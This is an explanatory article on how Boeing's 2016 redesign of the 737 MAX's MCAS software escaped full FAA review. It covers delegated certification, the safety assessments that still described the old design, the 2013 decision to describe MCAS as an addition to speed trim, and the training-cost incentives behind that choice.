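# The Boeing 737 MAX MCAS redesign and who decides when a change needs safety review

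## How a changed aircraft is certified, and what MCAS was for

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner that entered service in May 2017. It is the fourth generation of a design that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first approved in December 1967. Its flight-control software contained a new function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail without a command from the pilots. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

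In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing redesigned MCAS to act at lower speeds and to move the tail further. The FAA never assessed the expanded system as a whole. Investigators have disagreed about why, and much of their disagreement concerns the ordinary procedure for deciding which parts of a changed aircraft the regulator reviews again and who does the review.

### Larger engines on an old airframe

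Boeing launched the MAX in August 2011, a month after American Airlines placed a large order with Boeing's European competitor, Airbus. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, Boeing's executives feared that the cost and time of developing an all-new aircraft would lose them the market. They put new engines on the existing design instead.

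The 737 sits low, with its engines under the wings. The MAX's new engines burned less fuel but were larger, and in the old position they would have hung too close to the runway, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, and lengthened the nose gear by about eight inches. The new engine position changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. At high angles the engine casings produce lift, and because they sit ahead of the wing, that lift tips the nose further up. If the angle grows too large, air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the aircraft stalls.

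Two surfaces at the tail control pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at the back of the aircraft, and the elevator is a hinged panel along its rear edge. When a pilot pulls the control column back, the elevator rises, which forces the tail down and the nose up. Nobody could hold the column back for a whole flight, so pilots and automatic systems can also tilt the entire stabilizer until the nose stays at the same angle with no force on the column, an adjustment called trim. The stabilizer is much larger than the elevator, and if it tilts far enough nose-down, pulling the column back may no longer raise the nose.

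Handling rules require the control column to resist a pilot's pull more strongly as the aircraft nears a stall. The lift from the new engines weakened that resistance. MCAS restored it by tilting the stabilizer nose-down, so that the pilot had to pull harder to keep raising the nose. The Special Committee (2020), a panel of aviation experts that the US Secretary of Transportation appointed after the crashes, described the purpose of MCAS in terms of this column force. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure instead emphasized that the aircraft was more likely to pitch up and so at risk of a dangerous stall. The two accounts are compatible, but a regulator seems more likely to want a full review of software described as moving the tail to prevent a stall than of software described as correcting the feel of a control.

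Boeing built MCAS as an extension of the speed trim system, which earlier 737s had used safely for years. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack was abnormally high. The original version addressed only the high-speed wind-up turn, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. In this maneuver, which airline passengers should never experience, a pilot tightens a banked turn until the wing nears its limit.

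The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the fuselage, but MCAS on the accident aircraft used data from only one. A false high reading therefore made MCAS push the nose down just as a true one would. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS reset after five seconds and pushed it down again, for as long as the reading stayed high. In the summary of its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) lists seven safety issues. The first three are the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated commands, and the system's trim authority, meaning how far it could move the stabilizer.

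### Two crashes in five months

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta for Pangkal Pinang, Indonesia, on 29 October 2018 and crashed into the Java Sea thirteen minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. An Indonesian diver also died during the recovery. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 and crashed six minutes later, killing all 157 people on board.

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a Congressional Research Service study, draws on the accident investigations to describe much the same sequence on the Ethiopian and Lion Air flights. On the Ethiopian flight, the sensor that fed MCAS showed the nose about 75 degrees too high from takeoff. The other sensor's readings varied by a few degrees, which is normal in a climb. MCAS acted on the false reading and began trimming the nose down. For the last six or seven minutes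 of the Lion Air flight, the pilots repeatedly trimmed the nose up and MCAS pushed it down again. Both recordings end with the trim close to its nose-down limit and the aircraft in a steep descent.

On 7 November 2018, between the crashes, the FAA ordered airlines to give crews a procedure for stopping unwanted nose-down trim. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China and the European Union had done so. It lifted the grounding in November 2020, once Boeing had changed the software and the FAA had approved new pilot training.

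### From application to certificate

Before an airline can fly a new model, the FAA must issue a type certificate, which records that the design meets its safety rules. Separate certificates cover the factory and each aircraft it builds. The manufacturer must show that the design complies, and the FAA must find that it does. This usually takes five to eight years, and took five for the MAX, according to the Special Committee's dates.

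Boeing applied for certification in January 2012 and briefed the FAA on the design that spring. The application date determines which edition of the rules the FAA uses to judge the design.

In February 2014, Boeing and the FAA established the certification basis, the list of rules the aircraft had to meet, and they kept revising it into 2015. If a design has a novel feature that existing rules do not cover, the FAA writes a special condition, in effect a regulation for that one aircraft. The FAA records novel or disputed points, and how it resolved them, in issue papers.

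Certification plans come next, each stating how the manufacturer will show compliance with part of the certification basis by analysis, laboratory test or flight test. The MAX program had 93 detailed plans and 129 flight test plans. The FAA decided which plans its own staff would examine and which it would leave to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, and that division changed during the project.

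The next step is to make findings of compliance for each plan. Inspectors check that the parts under test match the drawings, engineers review the results, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft. They work from documents that include the system safety assessment, in which the manufacturer describes how a system can fail. Boeing's engineers first sorted the possible failures of each function by how much harm they could do. They then examined how each component might fail, how the crew would notice and what the crew would do. Finally, they calculated the probability of the worst outcomes. The depth of the analysis depends on the initial severity rating, so engineers examine a failure less closely if they first rate it as mild.

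A different branch of the FAA, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides what pilots must learn. It compared the MAX with the 737-800, the model Boeing had developed it from, and concluded that pilots qualified on the older aircraft could move to the new one without simulator training. The FAA finished its flight tests in February 2017 and issued the certificate on 8 March.

### What an amended certificate leaves alone

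The FAA certified the MAX by amending the 737's 1967 certificate. This is common. The FAA had amended that certificate for each new 737 model, and the certificate for the Airbus A320 family had gone through 43 amendments by 2020. A manufacturer needs a new certificate only if the changes are so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate practically the whole aircraft again. The FAA decided that the MAX's changes were not that extensive.

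For an amendment, a regulation known as the Changed Product Rule (14 CFR 21.101) settles which safety standards apply. Its starting point is strict. The change, and every area that the change affects, must meet the rules in force on the date of application. The manufacturer may then propose an older version of a rule in any of these cases:

- the change is not "significant";
- the change does not affect the area in question;
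- the newer rule would add nothing material to safety, or would be impractical to meet.

A change automatically counts as significant if the aircraft loses its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the earlier certificate no longer hold. In July 2012 the FAA found that the MAX as a whole was a significant change, so the first exception could not apply to the aircraft overall, but the others still could. As a result, some parts of the MAX had to meet the rules of 2012, some those of 1967, and some those of years in between.

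Areas that the change did not affect needed no new assessment, because the FAA had already found them compliant, they had been in service for years, and its engineers' time was better spent on other work. The Special Committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether a new certificate would have brought closer scrutiny of the MAX or a safer aircraft, and by its account all the experts said no. Many of them worked within the existing system, at the FAA or at manufacturers, so their agreement should not carry too much weight. But they have a point about MCAS, which fell within the review with or without a new certificate because it was new to the 737.

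Judging where an "affected area" ends is harder. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the Changed Product Rule and that the rule worked well for self-contained changes. But the rule did not require anyone to analyze all the ways a change might interact with the rest of the aircraft, including the crew.

### Company employees who act for the regulator

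The FAA delegates most compliance findings. Federal law, at 49 U.S.C. 44702(d), allows it to have qualified private persons do the examination, testing and inspection needed to issue a certificate. The FAA can withdraw a delegation at any time, and can reconsider and reverse a delegate's actions. The practice is older than the agency; Elias notes that private individuals were already helping federal inspectors in the 1920s.

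The FAA created the present form of delegation, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in 2005. Under an ODA, the FAA authorizes a company to run an internal unit whose members make findings on the agency's behalf. Boeing has had an ODA since 2009. During the MAX program, the unit's members were called authorized representatives. Boeing paid them, but they represented the FAA while doing delegated work, and the FAA regards such people as legally distinct from their employer and independent of it.

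An authorized representative could witness a test, inspect a part, or find that an analysis satisfied a rule already in the certification basis. The FAA treats some other decisions as the government's own. A representative could not approve unproven technology, a departure from FAA policy, an exemption, or a special condition, and could not accept a design as equally safe if it did not meet the letter of a rule. The FAA itself issues the type certificate.

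The FAA supervised Boeing's unit through its Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office in the Seattle area. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), citing an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), reports that the office had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The comparison is a little unfair because the office existed to supervise findings and could call on FAA specialists from elsewhere, and more than a quarter of Boeing's unit worked on manufacturing. But Boeing's unit still had about 40 engineering members for each FAA engineer or project manager in the office, counting only the 1,004 whom the Special Committee listed under engineering. The FAA engineers and project managers also had their own certification work, which the OIG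 found they struggled to balance with oversight.

The FAA had about 1,340 certification staff and some 7,500 designees nationwide. It says that without delegation, its workload would create a backlog that would delay new designs, including safer ones. It also argues that engineers who leave industry for government gradually lose touch with the latest technology, while a manufacturer's engineers work with it every day. If those engineers handle routine findings, the FAA can spend its own time on whatever is new or critical to safety. Canadian and European regulators also delegate, and Congress has repeatedly backed the practice.

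The Special Committee accepted this case and pointed to the safety record. Deaths on US air carriers fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers boarded in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal year 2019, as delegation grew. This drop is weak evidence for delegation, because training, procedures and technology also improved over those years. The 2019 figure also excludes both MAX crashes, which happened that fiscal year, because they involved foreign airlines.

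The argument from expertise seems stronger, provided that the FAA can tell which items are new or critical. To do that, it relies heavily on what the manufacturer tells it early in a project. The FAA also uses this information to decide between an amended and a new certificate, and to decide which plans to keep for itself. It makes its own determination in each case, but no regulation at the time required manufacturers to disclose the assumptions behind their designs. The FAA generally learned of the important assumptions while reviewing how the company proposed to show compliance.

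## How MCAS changed before certification, and which safety documents kept up

Boeing had worked on MCAS for more than three years when it redesigned the system in March 2016. By then its engineers had rated the system's possible failures, and Boeing and the FAA had agreed on who would review much of the safety paperwork. Investigators broadly agree on the dates and figures from this period. They disagree mostly about motives and causes.

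### The first design

Boeing's engineers first tried to correct the MAX's handling in the wind-up turn with vortex generators, small metal vanes on the wing. These did not do enough, so the engineers turned to software. Boeing already had a version of MCAS on the KC-46, an Air Force refueling tanker developed from its 767 airliner. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the tanker's version used at least two angle-of-attack sensors, could move the stabilizer only once per activation, and disengaged if the pilot pulled back on the control column. The version that entered service on the MAX had none of these safeguards.

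The first version of MCAS on the MAX did have two other protections. First, it acted only if both the angle of attack and the g-force (the load that people on board feel as extra weight in a tight turn) exceeded set values. These conditions occur together in a wind-up turn but hardly ever on an airline flight, so a false angle-of-attack reading alone would not normally have triggered MCAS. Second, there was a low limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, at most 0.6 degrees.

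On 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues the results of a simulator test in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn. One test pilot, helped by good teamwork in the cockpit, recognized the problem and reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", the worst of the four classes in Boeing's safety assessments. The engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would be too slow, or whether training would make them quick enough to justify the next class down, "hazardous", which Boeing settled on.

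A week later, a design memo included a cockpit light to tell pilots that MCAS had failed. Boeing dropped the light, and its chief engineer for commercial airplanes later testified that the existing warning light for the speed trim system served the same purpose. The decision also affected the safety ratings. In notes from a May 2014 meeting, a Boeing employee rated an MCAS failure as "minor" if the crew received a warning and "major" if not.

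MCAS already relied on a single sensor before the redesign. It read the left sensor on one flight and the right sensor on the next, and never compared them. In December 2015, one of Boeing's authorized representatives emailed colleagues to ask whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS or whether the software had some check. The software had no check that would have caught the false readings on the accident flights.

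### The stall problem and the meeting of 30 March 2016

The MAX first flew in January 2016. Boeing's test pilots found that it handled poorly near a stall at low speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called its stall behavior unacceptable with only the older speed trim system. The Review added that a possible tendency to pitch up near a stall with the flaps up was identified before Boeing introduced MCAS.

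Boeing's engineers proposed extending MCAS to cover the problem. An aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without turning hard, at the ordinary load of 1g, so MCAS could no longer require a high g-force to activate. It also had to tilt the stabilizer further, because slower air exerts less force on the tail.

On the morning of 30 March 2016, the engineers presented the plan to the MAX program's leaders at Boeing's site in Everett, Washington. Keith Leverkuhn, the program's general manager, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved it. Two days later, a manager in the stability and control group wrote in an email that the leaders had approved a flight-control configuration to improve basic stall behavior and an MCAS update for "a special case of high altitude, flaps up stall characteristics".

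The second description is much narrower than the system that resulted from the meeting. The redesigned MCAS could also activate at low altitude, minutes after takeoff, once the flaps were up. Teal later told the committee's staff that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a slow pilot response could be catastrophic.

The presentation included a plan for communicating with the FAA. Pilots from Boeing and the FAA would try the new software in a simulator in mid-June and fly it in mid-July. Boeing has since said that it told the FAA and foreign regulators many times that MCAS now worked at low speed, and that FAA staff saw it operate during certification flights. A few hours after the meeting, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

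*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by US accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the finished system worked. MCAS compared the sensor's angle-of-attack reading with a threshold that depended on the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. Once the angle of attack fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back to its original position. The finished system could also start again five seconds after a pilot adjusted the trim, but it is unclear whether the first design could.

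Boeing's own test pilots soon ran into the repeated activations. On 13 June 2016, a pilot flying a low-speed maneuver found that MCAS was undoing his attempts to trim. The authorized representative who had asked about the single sensor studied the flight data, noticed that MCAS was making the aircraft oscillate, and recommended a formal problem report. Over the next week, Boeing employees discussed by email what might go wrong:

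- One asked what would happen with a faulty angle-of-attack reading. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do on either accident flight.
- Another asked whether the trim problem was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabilizer far out of position.

At a meeting on 22 June, the participants decided to raise the angle at which MCAS activated, which would let pilots trim during the low-speed tests. They also discussed false sensor readings and concluded that MCAS needed no redesign, because its effect would be small compared with that of other systems reacting to the same fault. They judged all the changes too minor to need more flight tests.

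### What the higher limit meant for a pilot

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. Dividing each limit by that rate gives the time MCAS needed to reach it. The table covers the case where the pilot does nothing.

| | First design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest movement in one activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Time to reach it | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
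| Movement after 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| Movement after 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. Under the first design, MCAS would already have stopped by then, so the software limited how far the stabilizer moved even if the pilot reacted slowly. Under the redesign, MCAS would continue for another five seconds unless the pilot intervened, so the amount of movement depended on the pilot's reaction time.

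The accident flights fit this calculation. The NTSB reports that the first automatic nose-down movement lasted ten seconds on the Lion Air flight and nine on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, so MCAS used roughly its full new authority each time before it paused.

The published figure does not distinguish between the two versions of MCAS, so the first design may have moved the stabilizer at a different rate. This makes little difference to the comparison, because at any rate above 0.15 degrees per second the first design would have reached its limit within four seconds. At a lower rate, it would have moved the stabilizer less than that limit in the same time.

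In the 2012 simulator test, the stabilizer ran until the pilot reacted. If it ran at 0.27 degrees per second, it would have moved 2.7 degrees in ten seconds, more than four times the first design's limit but only slightly above the redesign's. The comparison is rough because the test took place in a high-speed maneuver, where each degree of movement has a larger effect.

That difference in effect helps explain why Boeing was not more worried. The redesign added low-speed values to a table of settings in the software, so how far MCAS could move the stabilizer now varied with speed, up to 2.5 degrees at the slow end. The force that air exerts on a tilted surface grows roughly with the square of its speed, so 2.5 degrees at half speed produces about as much force as 0.6 degrees at full speed. An engineer could reasonably see the two limits as the same correction adjusted for speed, and Boeing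 concluded that high-speed flight remained the critical case for MCAS.

This reasoning holds for one activation that the pilot quickly trims out. It is weaker if the nose stays down, because the aircraft gains speed and the same stabilizer movement has more effect. It also leaves out repeated activations. If a pilot's brief nose-up trim reset MCAS without reversing the stabilizer movement, two activations could move the stabilizer by almost 5 degrees, compared with 1.2 degrees under the old limit. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that after two activations without a correction, the control column became too heavy to move.

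FAA certification rules also required Boeing to show that pilots could control the MAX after the trim motor had run for three seconds in the wrong direction. Boeing used the ordinary electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second, which moved the stabilizer 0.6 degrees. This was the same as the first MCAS limit, but the match seems to be coincidental. At MCAS's own rate, three seconds would have moved the stabilizer about 0.8 degrees. A full activation of the redesigned system moved it four times as far as the test did.

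### The documents Boeing gave the FAA

Two certification plans covered MCAS, one for the elevator and stabilizer and the other for the autopilot and flight control computer. Teal told the committee's staff that a change to MCAS would require Boeing to update the plans. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated them to describe how MCAS worked once it was extended to low speed. The plans also did not explain that the MAX now depended on MCAS to meet rules on stall behavior.

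The panel found the same gap in the preliminary system safety assessment, an early version meant to show whether a proposed design can meet its safety targets. The panel also thought Boeing submitted it much too late for the FAA to influence the design of MCAS, because the agency was by then ready to authorize official inspections and flight tests.

The record is less clear for the functional hazard assessment, which contained Boeing's severity ratings. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS, up to the system's full authority, as "major" in normal flight. This meant the failure might reduce the crew's control or add to their work, and its probability had to be remote. The rating did not require Boeing to add a second sensor.

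According to the NTSB, Boeing reconsidered its hazard ratings after the March 2016 redesign. Its pilots tried the failure again in a motion simulator, and the ratings stayed the same. Yet the Joint Authorities Technical Review saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the later MCAS software. Both accounts can be true if Boeing ran the simulator sessions but never wrote them up as a formal analysis. Boeing handled repeated activations similarly. In a presentation to the FAA after the Lion Air crash, it said its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activations no worse than a single one. It said their reasons were in an email summarizing the June 2016 meeting, not in the formal certification records.

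Boeing gave the FAA only a summary of the hazard assessment, so the agency would have learned little about this from it. The details and the assumptions behind the ratings were in internal documents called coordination sheets.

### The internal record kept up

Boeing's coordination sheet on MCAS followed the design more closely than any other safety record. Boeing revised it on 30 March 2016, the day of the leadership meeting, changing the listed limit from 0.6 degrees in the July 2015 version to 2.5 degrees. It revised the sheet again on 5 July, two weeks after the meeting about repeated activations.

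Even so, Boeing had updated only part of the sheet. The passage on slow pilot reactions stayed almost the same from 2015 to 2018. It contained the "catastrophic" finding, but also a note that pilots had assessed the failure only in wind-up turns.

Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it could find no record of sharing any of these sheets with the FAA. At least four authorized representatives, who acted for the FAA, had prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies, so they had access to the new limit. There is no sign that they passed on the finding about slow reactions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the formal submissions would not have made the agency's technical staff aware of how far MCAS could move the stabilizer or which signals it used.

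### The final safety assessments

The final system safety assessments should have covered the new design and its hazards together. Boeing produced one for the stabilizer and one for the flight control computer. The FAA released Boeing's analysis of the stabilizer trim changes under freedom-of-information law, as *stablizer trim system* (2022). The analysis contains a hazard assessment, an analysis of single failures and a fault tree, which works backwards from a dangerous outcome to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

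Boeing concluded in the introduction that the changes met all applicable US and European requirements. It also stated that after any single failure of the trim system, the crew could continue to fly and land safely without exceptional skill or strength.

An annex to Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, shows when these assessments reached the FAA. In April 2015 the agency decided to review the stabilizer assessment itself. Boeing submitted a revised version in November 2016, eight months after the redesign. In December the FAA accepted it but left the approval to Boeing's own certification unit. In January 2017 the FAA rejected a revision of the flight control computer assessment because some information needed correction, but at the same time it authorized Boeing to approve the document once the company had made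 the edits. The FAA certified the MAX two months later.

These dates suggest that Boeing had time to include the redesign in both assessments, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that it had not. Boeing had based its safety assessment on Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which covered only high speeds. It added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The coordination sheet also has a Revision C, from October 2015, and a Revision D, from the day of the leadership meeting, so the letters probably refer to the same series. If so, the new versions of the assessments that the FAA received in the last months of the program still analyzed the old MCAS.

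Boeing decided that adding low-speed values did not require revising the assessment, because it considered high-speed flight the critical case. This decision was a change classification, a judgment about whether a change is large enough to need a new review. Boeing made it while the FAA was still certifying the system.

The FAA might have missed the gap even if it had read the safety assessment carefully. According to the Inspector General's 2020 timeline, which the House committee also quoted, the FAA's own review after the Lion Air crash found that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full system or its links to other systems from the assessment alone.

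Boeing also had an internal analysis of how single and multiple failures might spread through the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, Boeing considered only what it took to be the worst case, in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave a false reading. It had already rated this case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it introduced MCAS. As a result, the analysis never covered what happened on both accident flights, when one sensor gave a false reading while the other still worked.

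The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had never done an integrated safety assessment of MCAS as a complete function. After the crashes, an FAA advisory board examining Boeing's corrected software asked for more analysis. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that Boeing provided the final version of an integrated system safety assessment dated 25 August 2020 and the board accepted it.

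## The view that Boeing's control over how the change was described was the cause

The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure and the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General both put much of the blame on Boeing's control over how the importance of MCAS was described. The FAA relied largely on Boeing to learn what was new or dangerous in the MAX, and Boeing stood to save money if MCAS was considered neither.

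The OIG made the first part of this argument most directly. In its final report, which Gates quotes, it wrote that the FAA "relies on the manufacturer to identify which changes from previous aircraft models are significant". Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. The OIG was more cautious than the House staff about assigning blame. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and it criticized the FAA's guidance for contributing to a "significant misunderstanding" of the software.

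### Where the FAA looked instead

Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of the speed trim system that would act only in limited conditions. According to AIN's *IG report says Boeing withheld Max data* (2020), an aviation news report on the OIG's first findings, the FAA concentrated on what it considered high-risk areas: the larger engines, the modified landing gear, and the new electronically controlled spoilers (panels on top of the wing that reduce lift). FAA engineers never had a detailed discussion of MCAS with Boeing. Given what Boeing had told them, concentrating on those other areas was a reasonable use of a small staff.

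By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Of the program's 88 issue papers, four concerned flight controls and two concerned software, but none was specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought Boeing should have presented MCAS as a new feature, because it differed in important ways from the version on the Air Force tanker. The panel also thought FAA technical staff would probably have demanded an issue paper if they had known the details, since MCAS moved the stabilizer to change the feel of the control column, a use the FAA had not seen before. The panel made this judgment in hindsight, but it included FAA specialists who knew what normally prompts an issue paper.

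Two other labels affected how closely anyone reviewed MCAS. One was "safety critical", which nobody applied to MCAS. The House committee argues that this label would have required a more thorough review. At a hearing in May 2019, the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, asked the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, whether MCAS was safety-critical. Elwell answered that he had not made the designation but that MCAS seemed safety-critical to him. The other label was Boeing's own severity rating. Insurance Journal (2020), also reporting on the OIG's findings, notes that the milder rating let Boeing avoid more complex safety assessments.

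An engineer who checks a description against the manufacturer's documents can find only the errors that show up in those documents, and Boeing's formal safety assessment still covered the old, high-speed MCAS. This limited the FAA's ability to check these labels, although it did not have to accept any of them. The FAA makes its own determination, as the Special Committee stressed, and it had kept the stabilizer safety assessment for itself until December 2016. Some FAA test pilots knew about the wider range, but the engineers responsible for certification did not. Steven Bradbury, the Transportation Department's general counsel, acknowledged in a memo that certification relies on "complete, candid information from manufacturers". The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* quotes the memo.

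### The naming decision of 2013

The best evidence that Boeing chose its description with the regulator in mind comes from a meeting in May 2013. Boeing recorded the issue in an entry dated 21 May in a database for tracking compliance work. The entry began with a complaint about cost: "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because manuals, training and maintenance instructions would have to change. Boeing also recorded a recommendation to look into dropping the name MCAS and covering the function under "revised speed trim".

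In an email of 7 June summarizing the group's decisions, one employee wrote that if Boeing emphasized that MCAS was a new function, there might be "greater certification and training impact". The group therefore planned to keep using the name MCAS internally but to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. They would make sure that a presentation to the European regulator was consistent with this, and would ask an authorized representative in Boeing's autoflight group whether the strategy was acceptable.

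Boeing employees asked a representative who was supposed to act for the FAA to approve a plan to limit the FAA's interest in MCAS, and they put their reason in writing. The representative agreed. The House committee reasonably treats this as one of the clearest failures of delegation in the program.

Boeing's lawyers answered the charge in a September 2020 letter to the committee. They wrote that Boeing employees had told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name many times over many years, and had expressly called it new. They also wrote, about the 2013 meeting, that the team had recommended keeping the name and that its manager had accepted the recommendation and closed the item.

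In July 2014 Boeing's technical pilots gave Southwest Airlines a 75-page training presentation with two slides explaining that MCAS would push the nose down on its own once the angle of attack passed a set value. Boeing would probably not have shown these slides to one of its largest customers if it had been trying to conceal the existence of MCAS. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, some of which described it as new, and that the speed trim description was technically accurate. It objects to what Boeing emphasized, and points out that Boeing's letter left out the half of the 2013 recommendation about what to tell outsiders.

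The description was accurate about MCAS's place in the software but explained poorly what MCAS did. Indonesian investigators noted that MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than speed trim did, and that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for speed trim.

The date of the meeting complicates the case against Boeing. It took place three years before the low-speed redesign, so the employees there cannot have been trying to hide that change. Calling the first version, with its much lower limit, a modest addition to an existing system was defensible, whatever the motive. By the summer of 2016 that description was much harder to defend, yet according to the OIG's final report, Boeing's briefings to the FAA mentioned the expansion while minimizing its significance.

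The 2013 record is weak evidence that anyone set out to hide the redesign. The committee concedes that the meeting included no senior officials and that, in isolation, one could perhaps dismiss it. But the record does help explain how the redesign got through without a full review. The FAA had formed its view of MCAS early, while it was deciding what to examine closely. To change that view, someone at Boeing would have had to tell the right people at the FAA that the earlier description was no longer accurate, and Boeing's employees had already identified the drawbacks of doing so.

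### What it was worth to avoid the simulator

The "training impact" in the 2013 email refers to Boeing's goal for the whole MAX program, which was to need no extra pilot training above Level B. When a manufacturer changes an aircraft, the FAA decides how much extra training pilots of the older model need, on a scale from Level A to Level E. At Level A, a pilot may only have to read a bulletin. Level B covers differences that have minor effects on procedures, and a pilot can learn them from lectures or a computer course followed by a test. Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself.

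Teal, the chief project engineer, had connected MCAS with this goal before the naming meeting. On 4 May 2013 he emailed senior colleagues a list of 14 unresolved risks and design choices. One was keeping the training to 16 hours or less at Level B, and the concerns he listed included an autopilot change that adding MCAS had made necessary. He later told the committee's staff that Level B training "was a design objective" and that his job was to see that the aircraft met all its requirements, including those of regulators and customers.

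Airlines valued this because those already flying the 737-800 could move their pilots to the MAX without taking them off the schedule for simulator sessions. In a 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest $1 million off the price of each MAX if pilots needed simulator training. That was about one percent of the price per aircraft in Lion Air's November 2011 order, which came to $22 billion for 230 aircraft, or about $96 million each. Boeing would have owed the discount on every MAX that Southwest bought, and other airlines would have had their own retraining costs to weigh against the price of an Airbus.

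The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* (2020) links the 2013 description of MCAS to this goal, and Boeing's records support the link. The goal itself was not improper. Airlines wanted it, and pilots who move between two models are better off if the models behave alike. But Boeing adopted it years before the design was final, so everyone who later had to describe a new system had a reason to make it sound familiar.

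The same incentive applied to the pilots' manual. On the day of the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual. He assured the agency that the system operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", a statement that later figured in criminal charges. The committee could not establish whether he knew about the redesign at the time. Teal and Leverkuhn, who had approved it, both said that someone should have told him, but neither was certain that anyone had.

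Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, gave a different reason for the omission in October 2019, testifying that the aim was to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft rather than to educate them on the details of its systems. The committee rejected this explanation because the 2013 minutes mention cost and training but not overloaded pilots. Both motives could easily have been present, though, since people who want to avoid a training requirement may find it easy to believe that pilots can do without the information. In January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training material remained valid. It gave up this position only after the second crash.

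The House committee found that Boeing intentionally sought in 2013 to keep MCAS from being defined as a new function. But it wrote that it was "difficult to know" whether the later omissions, from the manuals and about the test data, were deliberate deception or poor judgment. The committee's charge is narrower than the one much of the press coverage suggested, and the documents support it better.

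### Warnings that stayed inside the company

The authorized representative asked colleagues at Boeing about the single sensor and later about the repeated activations. Neither question reached the FAA, which he was supposed to represent.

According to the committee, Boeing and its representative chose not to share such concerns because no rule specifically required them to. The committee also thinks that Boeing didn't investigate the concerns thoroughly enough. Boeing replied that its experts and pilots had considered the problem and judged that a crew could manage it with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures".

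Boeing's answer addresses whether the engineers took the question seriously, but does not explain why only Boeing employees got to settle it. The notes of the June 2016 meeting describe the trim problem as an "easy fix" with "no real requirement violation". Once colleagues had answered the engineer's questions in those terms, he had little reason to take the matter to the FAA. An FAA engineer might have accepted the same answers, but the agency would then have known that MCAS could activate repeatedly at low speed, and its specialists could have asked for the analysis behind Boeing's conclusion.

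Part of the trouble was that representatives often helped develop a system as company engineers and then judged it for the FAA. According to Gates, the OIG recommended that the FAA examine possible conflicts of interest where the same engineers assess certification requirements and finalize design details. The OIG concluded that the structure of Boeing's unit did not make its members independent enough.

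### The survey on undue pressure

In November 2016, while certification of the MAX was at its busiest, Boeing surveyed its certification unit about pressure from managers and colleagues. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of the more than 520 people who responded, 39 percent believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80 percent of those had experienced it more than once. In their comments, they cited high workload, schedules, and confusion over their double role as representative and company expert.

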